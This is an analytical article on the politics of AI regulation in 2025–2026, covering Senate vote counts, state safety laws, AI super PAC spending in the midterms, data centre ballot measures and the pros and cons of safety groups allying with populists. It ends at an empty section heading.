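These sums assume that Democrats all vote together, which is optimistic for anything as drastic as the superintelligence ban. Hawley is an obvious first Republican vote, but a bill needs at least five more Republicans even if Trump is willing to sign it. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

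Trump's signature therefore matters more than any one senator's vote. If he supported a testing bill, many Republicans would probably follow, and its backers wouldn't need 67 Senate votes to override a veto. This is why Bannon's approach makes some sense, although populists have had little success in persuading Trump so far.

Democrats could also attach an AI rule to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025. Trump might still veto the bill, as he did in December 2020, partly because it left Section 230 in place. Congress overrode that veto with the support of many Republicans. But they were defending military pay and weapons programmes, and some might not have voted to override if the bill had included an AI rule unpopular with Republicans.

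The change of majority will matter most in committee. Hawley's bill and Sanders's moratorium both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, wants light regulation. By June 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action on Hawley's bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The new chair will probably be Maria Cantwell, the committee's most senior Democrat. She worked with Blackburn to remove the ban on state laws, but Transformer reported in the spring that she was open to negotiating over the White House's AI framework. She could give these bills a hearing and still prefer her own compromise.

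### State laws that did pass

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, so agreement is possible. But all three have Democratic governors and legislatures, and none of the laws looks much like the populists' proposals.

After vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for a report on how California should regulate advanced AI. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. The report recommended more openness from companies and protection for employees who report dangers, and Scott Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match much of it. SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety protocols and incident reports but dropped its yearly audits and full-shutdown requirement. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

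The state Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 in September 2025. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so they could have passed it without Republican votes. Experts shaped the content of the law more directly than they had with SB 1047, and Anthropic's support helped give it political cover. The law's mildness is a simpler explanation for why it passed than regulatory capture, although people who suspect capture can point to that support.

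New York's RAISE Act attracted much broader support. It passed the state Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. The legislature's version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, whom the industry lobbied heavily, insisted on changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

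New York's lopsided votes may overstate support for the bill. Legislators knew that the governor could demand changes before signing, and voting for AI safety carried little risk for them in the meantime. Still, a bipartisan majority did support a stricter rule than New York ended up with.

Illinois went further than either state. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Democrats hold about two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so they did not need Republican votes either. Of the remedies, audits depend most on trust in experts, but that does not seem to have prevented the bill from passing.

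There is little sign that populist groups decided any of these votes. New York and California had finished voting before the Future of Life Institute published its petition against superintelligence and before Humans First existed. Illinois acted when public anger about AI was much stronger, so populism is more likely to have helped there. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) mentions the Illinois bill in an account of progressives fighting the industry, but the timing alone does not show that they changed any votes. Populists more clearly helped to defeat preemption, which could have stopped states from enforcing these laws.

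### Child safety is easier, up to a point

The allies agree more easily when a law deals with harm to children or to identifiable victims. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8 and, in the same month, passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, by 33 to 3. At least three Republicans must have supported the chatbot bill. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

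Congress has also agreed on a law. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Websites have 48 hours to remove an image after a victim complains. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. Cruz was its main Republican sponsor, and weeks later he led the attempt to block state AI laws, so a vote for a narrow law like this is very weak evidence of a politician's views on AI safety.

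Even child safety rules become contentious when they get stricter. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a tougher bill on children's chatbots, saying it might amount to banning minors from using them. In Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House. Adams reported that Blackburn told The Daily Signal the House's newer version removed the duty of care. She said she would insist on the Senate version and on the GUARD Act, a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would bar minors from using AI companions.

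The 91 votes in favour were well above the 67 that the Senate needs to override a veto. The bill still did not become law, because House leaders could decline to hold a vote on it. Advocates of rules on catastrophic risk should expect at least as much trouble, since they have fewer votes and no grieving parents who can testify at hearings.

### How populists voted in Europe

The European Parliament is a useful comparison with the American pattern because populist parties there hold seats and vote under their own names. On 13 March 2024, it approved the European Union's AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The law bans a few uses of AI, restricts uses it classes as high-risk and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models.

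The centre-right, centre-left, liberal and Green groups had about 491 members. Even if all of them voted yes, at least 32 of the votes in favour came from other members. Some members were absent, so the true number was probably closer to 90. By the same rough estimate, about half of the members present from outside the four groups voted yes. Most of the Parliament's populists sat outside those groups, in the two groups further to the right, in the Left group or among the unattached members.

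So populists did not oppose the AI Act as a bloc, but the four mainstream groups could have passed it without them. This estimate assumes those groups were united, and it cannot separate left populists from right populists, or either from the conservatives who sat with them.

Two years later, in March 2026, the Parliament voted on a European Commission proposal to postpone many of the rules for high-risk uses. Members backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. After the 2024 elections, the same four groups had only about 450 members, so more than a hundred supporters of the delay must have come from outside them. The Left group and the unattached members were too few to supply all of these votes, so dozens must have come from the groups furthest to the right. Those members voted to give companies more time, alongside most of the parties they usually call the elite.

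## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors funded much of the campaigning over who would write the country's AI laws. Their money supported both candidates who favour light regulation and candidates who want safety rules. Two smaller groups campaigned against politicians they considered too friendly to the industry.

### Who paid for what

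The best-funded network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. By October it had raised more than $140 million, though Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

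Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later as a counterweight. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads it. It has two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

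Gage counts the two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as left populists. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Some of its own money comes from the AI industry, though from employees rather than owners, and its other donors include teachers' and professors' unions. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Democratic strategists, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

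Both groups talked about AI in their advertisements, but Curi (2026) pointed out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Leading the Future and Public First mostly did not. Many voters therefore saw advertisements from AI donors that didn't mention AI.

### Why the totals differ

Reported spending by AI groups ranges from $29 million to $250 million. The figures differ mainly because they cover different groups and periods, and because some measure money raised rather than spent.

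*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts only groups that promote AI. A CNBC count that Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) republished stops at the end of June. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) adds up what companies and rich individuals gave, including any money not yet spent. The largest figure, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes about $170 million that cryptocurrency companies spent.

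| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups, to late October | Rouhandeh |
| $44 million | Spending by the two big networks on 40 candidates, to the end of June | Rep. Ted Lieu's office |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two big networks in primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending by all AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | Gage |
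| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Sataua |
| More than $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors, to September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The two most comparable totals, $72.3 million and $79 million, come from trackers that sort committees differently. For example, the trackers put the tech right's spending on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, at $3.2 million and $4.8 million.

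Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by the tech right and $44.4 million by safety groups and left populists combined. Supporters of regulation thus spent more on congressional candidates than their opponents did, which makes it harder for them to claim to be the side without money. But these totals exclude Meta's separate $65 million effort aimed at state legislatures (Dayen 2026). They also exclude the large sum that Leading the Future raised but did not spend on candidates. The group still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign. Some of the rest went to a nonprofit called Build American AI, but the published figures do not account for all of it.

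These sums are small by the standards of American elections. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of that spending. They could still dominate a single primary, where few people vote and candidates often have little money of their own.

### Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam

In March 2026, AI safety donors and left populists backed different candidates in a Democratic primary in North Carolina. Valerie Foushee, who represented the state's fourth congressional district, faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner. Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that supports progressive challengers, endorsed Allam. She backed Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres and promised to help residents fight a proposed data centre in the town of Apex. Foushee did not support the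 Apex project either, but thought local leaders should decide.

NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reported that Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1.6 million to help Foushee. Her own campaign had raised a little over $550,000 by 11 February. According to a Justice Democrats staff member writing in The Nation (2026), none of the advertisements for her mentioned AI. The advertisements presented her as an opponent of Trump and his immigration raids.

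Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, roughly one percentage point. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam said in conceding.

The money could easily have changed 1,200 votes, but nobody can show that it did. Foushee was the incumbent, and another group with no connection to AI spent $600,000 supporting her. A super PAC that opposes the pro-Israel lobby spent nearly $1 million supporting Allam, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). Dayen wrote a week before the vote that Foushee had been far behind in outside spending until Public First began spending.

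Both candidates said they wanted to regulate AI. Public First probably preferred Foushee because she was one of three co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, where she could influence a bill much sooner than a newcomer. It also spent $300,000 on Josh Gottheimer, another of the co-chairs. Dayen thought this might be a conflict of interest, since an AI company was helping pay for advertisements that benefited two of the three people in charge of their party's AI policy.

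Allam's last advertisement criticised Foushee for benefiting from the money of Anthropic, whose AI the American military had reportedly used in its attack on Iran. At a rally in Apex, Allam mocked the super PAC's name, Jobs and Democracy, and said its backers were trying to clean up their image. Anthropic's reputation for caution did not protect Foushee from this criticism, because Allam was objecting to a rich company choosing a member of Congress, whatever its views on safety.

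Sanders agrees with safety groups that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he campaigned against their candidate. Something similar happened in San Francisco, where Scott Wiener, the author of California's main AI safety bills, ran for Nancy Pelosi's old seat. His rivals included Saikat Chakrabarti, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Public First backed Wiener, who won the seat in November.

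### Company money and distrust

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's twelfth district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future gained little from its victory. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, so the attacks may have made him better known.

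In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). He treated the two companies as a single outside power, even though he wanted much the same laws as the candidate Anthropic's allies had supported.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, groups Anthropic and OpenAI together in "Big AI", which it describes as a tiny group that spends money to decide how the government will regulate it. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Houghtaling (2026), in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race*, asked what Anthropic's allies were "really after" in a race for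 a House seat in Ohio.

When safety groups take company money, the right can accuse them of regulatory capture and the left can accuse them of oligarchy. These accusations can also hurt safety researchers with no connection to Anthropic, because few voters know which groups take the company's money.

Public First has a reasonable defence. Its opponents had announced a fund of around $100 million and targeted Bores as a warning to others. If nobody had helped him, legislators might have concluded that supporting AI safety rules would end their careers. Public First also supports laws that would bind its main known donor, and it works with both parties, which a group that cared only about electing Democrats would not do.

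When Anthropic announced its second gift in July, it said that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). That restriction matters legally but is less reassuring politically, because if Anthropic covers a nonprofit's education budget, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that a spokesman for Public First Action would not tell the publication what share of the group's funds could go to elections.

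It is also unclear how much of the network Anthropic pays for. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on White's tracker, calls the company the network's chief funder. But Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. If the July gift was the only later donation, Anthropic's share rose to about 40%. The other donors could be Anthropic employees and investors, or people with no stake in AI, and Public First could settle the question by naming them.

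Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this criticism from a position sympathetic to AI safety. It pointed out that Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all its donors, while Public First routes money through a nonprofit that discloses none. The contrast is awkward for people who want AI companies to be more open.

### What happened in November

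Here are the November results for the main groups, from Gage's summary and Sataua's list of competitive races:

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates whom Leading the Future backed in competitive races | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (Republicans) |
| Democrats whom Public First backed | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None listed |
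| Republicans whom Public First backed | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed | None | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (Republicans) |
| Candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Republicans); Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) |

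Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That depends on whether Moskowitz's Florida district counts as competitive. Sataua treats it as competitive, and Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4% with about $260,000 in help from Leading the Future's network. Buckhout is also a doubtful example of such a loss, because White found that the network spent its $509,000 on her primary, which she won. The clearest defeat was Graham's. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

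Spending in safe seats inflates a super PAC's success rate. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry's main network boasted of winning 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Every Democrat Public First backed in November won, but Bores lost his primary in June. The group had spent far more on him than on any November winner in the table whose total has been reported. Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, was the only Republican it backed who won, and he was running against an independent. Defending Our Values had spent about $857,000 supporting Singer in Florida and more than $1 million supporting De La Cruz in Texas, and both lost.

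The two populist groups claim eleven wins from eleven targets. Husted, a senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so they opposed ten people. White confirmed in a post-election count that Husted, Marshall and Buckhout lost, and Sataua reported that Flint conceded. On the morning after the election, White considered Feely's race in Arizona and Gomez's in California too close to call. By 6 November, Gage listed both men as losers, citing Semafor, and cited CBS and Politico for the defeats of the four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together opposed.

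### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won every race in the table that they contested against a Republican. Anyone could have predicted the winners of those races from the candidates' parties, without knowing who had paid for the advertisements.

The Florida race is a useful check because it reversed the usual pattern. Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, the Democrat, while Public First spent more than three times as much on Singer, the Republican. If voters had favored candidates backed by safety money over those backed by industry money, Singer should have benefited, yet he lost by five points. One race proves little, but this result fits an explanation based on party much better than one based on AI.

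Rich donors with no particular interest in AI regulation lost too. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, describes defeats for Elon Musk's favoured candidate in Texas and for two billionaires who ran for office. Voters may have been angry at billionaires in general or just voting against Republicans, whom most of these donors supported. California's proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the election, so anger at the rich evidently had limits even in a very Democratic state.

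In Ohio, cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to save Husted's seat and failed. Gold (2026) reports in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together had $2.5 million for advertisements against Husted and Marshall combined. The share used against Husted is unlikely to have decided the race, since the far larger spending on his side was not enough to win it.

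Gomez's defeat is the populists' best example because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain it. He was a Democrat who lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. But voters in a left-wing Los Angeles district may have preferred a socialist for many reasons, and Guardrails Alliance was only one of the groups trying to persuade them.

To measure the effect of the advertisements, a researcher would need to compare targeted Republicans with equally vulnerable ones whom neither group targeted. If untargeted Republicans did nine points worse against their opponents than in the last election, and targeted ones did eleven points worse, the advertisements might account for about two points. Even this comparison could mislead, because campaigners choose targets partly on information that researchers lack, such as private polls. The most reliable test would be to show the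 advertisements only in randomly chosen areas.

A simpler comparison for Graham is with other Republicans running statewide in South Carolina on the same day. If she did much worse than they did, that would suggest that the data centre nickname, or something else about her, lost her votes. If she did about as well, the wave is probably the main explanation.

Legislators who saw ten out of ten targets lose could become more nervous about accepting AI money before this research is done, whether or not the money made anyone lose a seat. Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will return for 2028.

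### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The industry lost 40 of them, almost 20 of which were in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are better evidence of what people think about AI's physical expansion than the congressional races are, because people voted on the issue directly rather than choosing between candidates with party labels. But they are not a representative sample, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already agree with them.

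Local campaigns against data centres usually concern the building and its neighbours:

- **Water.** This is the reason that news reports cite most often. At a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the speakers mentioned it. Understanding AI considers the worry exaggerated, because factories and farms use much more.
- **Power prices.** Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and utilities sometimes spread the cost of new equipment across all their customers.
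- **Land.** Many opponents live in the countryside and want it to stay rural.
- **Tax.** Residents may object to tax breaks for developers, especially if a finished data centre will employ few people.

None of these complaints is specific to AI, since a data centre for streaming films would use land and power too. Understanding AI also notes that factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centres have met almost no opposition. Someone who wanted to slow down AI would have as much reason to object to those factories, so most protesters probably have narrower aims. Blocking a data centre in one town may also just move it elsewhere. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a data centre in Matthews and then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away.

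An NBC exit poll suggests the subject mattered to voters beyond these towns. Gage reports that 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, so someone who cared only about their electricity bill could give the same answer as someone who feared extinction. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape key races. That is plausible, particularly in South Carolina, but a voter can have several major factors, and the poll does not show how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI.

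Opposition to data centres is much more bipartisan among voters than in Congress. Rouhandeh describes a scorecard in which Newsweek rated members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters who helped defeat a local project may have a representative who supports the next one.

The Senate race in Michigan was probably the closest thing to a vote on catastrophic risk from AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He won with support from Guardrails Alliance. But he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and it was a very good year for Democrats, so his win may not reflect concern about catastrophic risk.

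## What safety groups gain and lose by allying with populists

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk want to campaign on it alongside complaints about jobs and the cost of living, as Abdul El-Sayed did in Michigan, because populists have the voters that safety groups mostly lack. Others expect populists to drop the issue as soon as it conflicts with something their voters want more.

The argument for an alliance has three premises:

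1. Experts who lobby alone are too weak to beat the industry's money.
2. Populists bring voters.
3. What populists want is compatible with reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether experts can win alone

For years, safety researchers kept their arguments away from the public, partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But Transformer argues that staying quiet left the public debate to lobbyists and populists. By February 2026, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, were meeting Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley.

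Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer that April, called it "optimistic, if not naive" to bet on enforceable technocratic solutions. He thought populism might be the only way to get existential risk considered at all, though the foundations of a coalition with populists looked "shaky" to him. Alexander McCoy, who was then organising the left wing of Humans First, said AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power" unless it allies with larger constituencies. In his view, Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

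The record since 2025 supports this premise only in part. Three Democratic states have passed laws on catastrophic risk without much visible help from populists, and the industry did not outspend its opponents on congressional candidates in 2026. But those laws require at most disclosure and audits, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

### Whose voters

When Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people act, extinction came last, so a campaign only about extinction will probably stay small. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he meant talking to people about their children or the local data centre.

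Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, made the fullest case against this approach in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that 5,000 activists matter to a legislator less for their own votes than as a sign that many other voters agree with them. If she learns that a donor recruited them, they become much weaker evidence of what other voters think, and she may start to discount calls from people who would have phoned her office anyway. Leicht thinks senators turned against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. He also says senior officials in Trump's administration were already watching where safety money went.

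Critics of Humans First made almost the same accusation the following year, and programmes that train social media creators to talk about AI risk may lend it support. The accusation does little damage to opponents of data centres, who have won dozens of local votes. It could do more damage to demands that few people make unprompted, such as government tests of advanced models, because a politician who suspects that donors are behind such a demand has little independent evidence that her voters share it.

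Allying with these voters also ties safety groups to the voters' party. One reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement "is not going to move a right wing administration". Democrats will soon control Congress, but Trump can still veto their bills.

### Whether the demands fit together

McCoy describes job losses, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of the power of billionaires who answer to nobody, and he thinks people who fear extinction are trying to address the same problem. A reader who replied to Hashim argued more practically that most populists want cheap electricity and don't want to lose their jobs to a computer, and that neither wish conflicts with preventing a catastrophe. The reader thought trust was missing. Sanders can talk about extinction without sounding like an advertisement for AI companies, partly because he also takes up environmental complaints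 that many safety advocates consider unimportant.

But compatible demands can still compete. Suppose a bill limits electricity prices, protects workers from layoffs and requires tests of advanced models. The industry offers to stop fighting it if the sponsors remove the tests. Unions and environmental groups would still get everything they wanted, so they would have little reason to refuse.

Hashim calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht's point that environmental and labour groups have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies". Leicht expects the partners to give up safety when they have to compromise.

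Hashim's main evidence was the launch of the data centre moratorium bill in March 2026. Sanders spoke at length about the risk of extinction. His co-sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also used the word "existential", but about immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expects her to take over from Sanders as the leading left populist and doubts that AI safety will remain a left-populist concern when she does.

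Events have since gone better for safety groups than he feared. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported in August that Sanders had written to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". The next month he and Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence, which is mainly meant to prevent catastrophe. With Casar's support, the concern no longer depends on one senator in his eighties. But none of these bills has got far enough for its sponsors to have to make concessions, which is when Hashim and Leicht expect safety to lose. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s followers lost in a similar way when the farm lobby opposed their demands on pesticides.

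Potential allies may also want things that have nothing to do with AI. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and their colleagues report that the people who felt most threatened by AI, 37.5% of respondents, also favoured restrictions on immigration. A campaign built around these people could easily lose the support of progressives.

### New enemies and old suspicions

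Leicht doubts that AI safety advocates can keep a mass movement focused on policies that would help. Movements need a simple demand that lasts, but researchers keep changing their minds about which rules would help. If activists had rallied a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules for any model that used more than 10^25 computing operations, he thinks their demand would be unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can measure how much a law has reduced the risk of extinction.

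His comparison is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not transfer them to another cause. That example is less convincing now, because many of the same voters have regrouped behind Reform UK and the same leader, Nigel Farage. A populist movement can apparently survive a change in its demands if supporters trust the person making them. This would help Sanders more than a safety group.

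An alliance also exposes safety groups to their partners' enemies. Few people outside the field can tell one AI safety organisation from another, so Leicht expects opponents to blame all of them for a movement's worst moments. He cites research on environmental protest suggesting that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly separate. Safety groups would struggle to appear separate because so many of them share funders.

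Some populists distrust established safety groups. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused these groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. In Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, he said progressives had made the influence of big money "a major divide in our politics this cycle". On that view, a network that takes Anthropic's money and spends against a candidate Sanders endorsed is on the wrong side of the divide. Safety groups that want Shakir's trust might therefore have to give up Anthropic, their largest known corporate donor, and would then depend even more on their populist allies.

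### Three hundred people in London

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI wants a global halt to developing more advanced AI, mainly because of the risk of extinction. Pull the Plug is more concerned with harms that AI is already causing. Its founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The coalition asked the British government for a global pause on frontier research and for citizens' assemblies with binding powers over AI, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

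Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned AI. Marchers talked to the reporter about water use and the theft of artists' work.

Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, had mixed feelings about attending a Pause AI march. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, Hazelden (2026) called most of the speeches "frankly dumb". One speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power data centres, which Hazelden does not consider a bad thing. The march felt to him like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", and he didn't want to lend weight to that.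 He thought groups should be able to ally despite deep disagreements, but felt the other side wasn't cooperating. He said he would feel better about having gone if journalists covered the march as being about extinction.

sayyesdono, whose politics were the opposite, had the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. He disliked the "doomer" rhetoric and thought the speakers were hyping AI. Each may just have noticed the speeches that annoyed him most.

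The extinction argument can lose prominence in a coalition even when nobody is hostile to it. After the march, people sat at tables to discuss their fears about AI and what to do about them. Three of the six people at Hazelden's table were mainly worried about extinction. The final summary for the whole room put extinction first, but as one item in a long list. Another table reported that its members could all agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

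*One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its work, calls the march "a great success of coalition building" and says PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers. A marcher who had looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If so, PauseAI brought about 75 people, not many more than it had drawn alone. The review argues that PauseAI's name guards well against drift because it contains the group's main demand. The name probably helps PauseAI stay focused on that demand, but it does not control what a partner's speakers talk about.

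Three weeks later, about 200 people marched in San Francisco with a much narrower demand. They wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if every other major company did the same. Earlier American safety protests had drawn about 25 people. Michaël Trazzi, the main organiser, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand AI companies' employees could support and had not tried to hold the largest possible protest. The writer Robin Sloan joined another march for the same demand in July. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD".

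The narrow demand attracted about two-thirds as many people as the broad coalition. The comparison is rough because San Francisco has an unusual number of AI researchers, and neither crowd was large enough to worry legislators. But the London coalition drew only modestly more people, and it put off at least one person who agreed with PauseAI about nearly everything.

### Job warnings and trust in democracy

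An alliance with populists would mean talking a lot about jobs, and a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that this has a drawback. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after controls for political, demographic and technology-related factors. The data come from 2021, before ChatGPT. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, so people were only slightly pessimistic.

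The researchers then ran experiments on nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants saw a scenario in which AI replaced human workers, and others saw one in which it created jobs. Those who saw the replacement scenario reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large" but gives no figure, so the effect is hard to compare with those in other experiments.

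The experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so they do not show that warnings about jobs lower trust by themselves. The hopeful scenario may have raised trust while the gloomy one did little. Battiston and colleagues did include people who read no message, and compared with that group, a pessimistic statement about jobs had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition.

That pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers. Hearing that AI will take their jobs may discourage people less if they also hear what the government could do about it. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo similarly recommends telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's future. Neither study tested this directly. It is worth testing because safety laws usually rely on government testers, so safety groups have more to lose from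 distrust than most of their allies do.

### The attacks of April 2026

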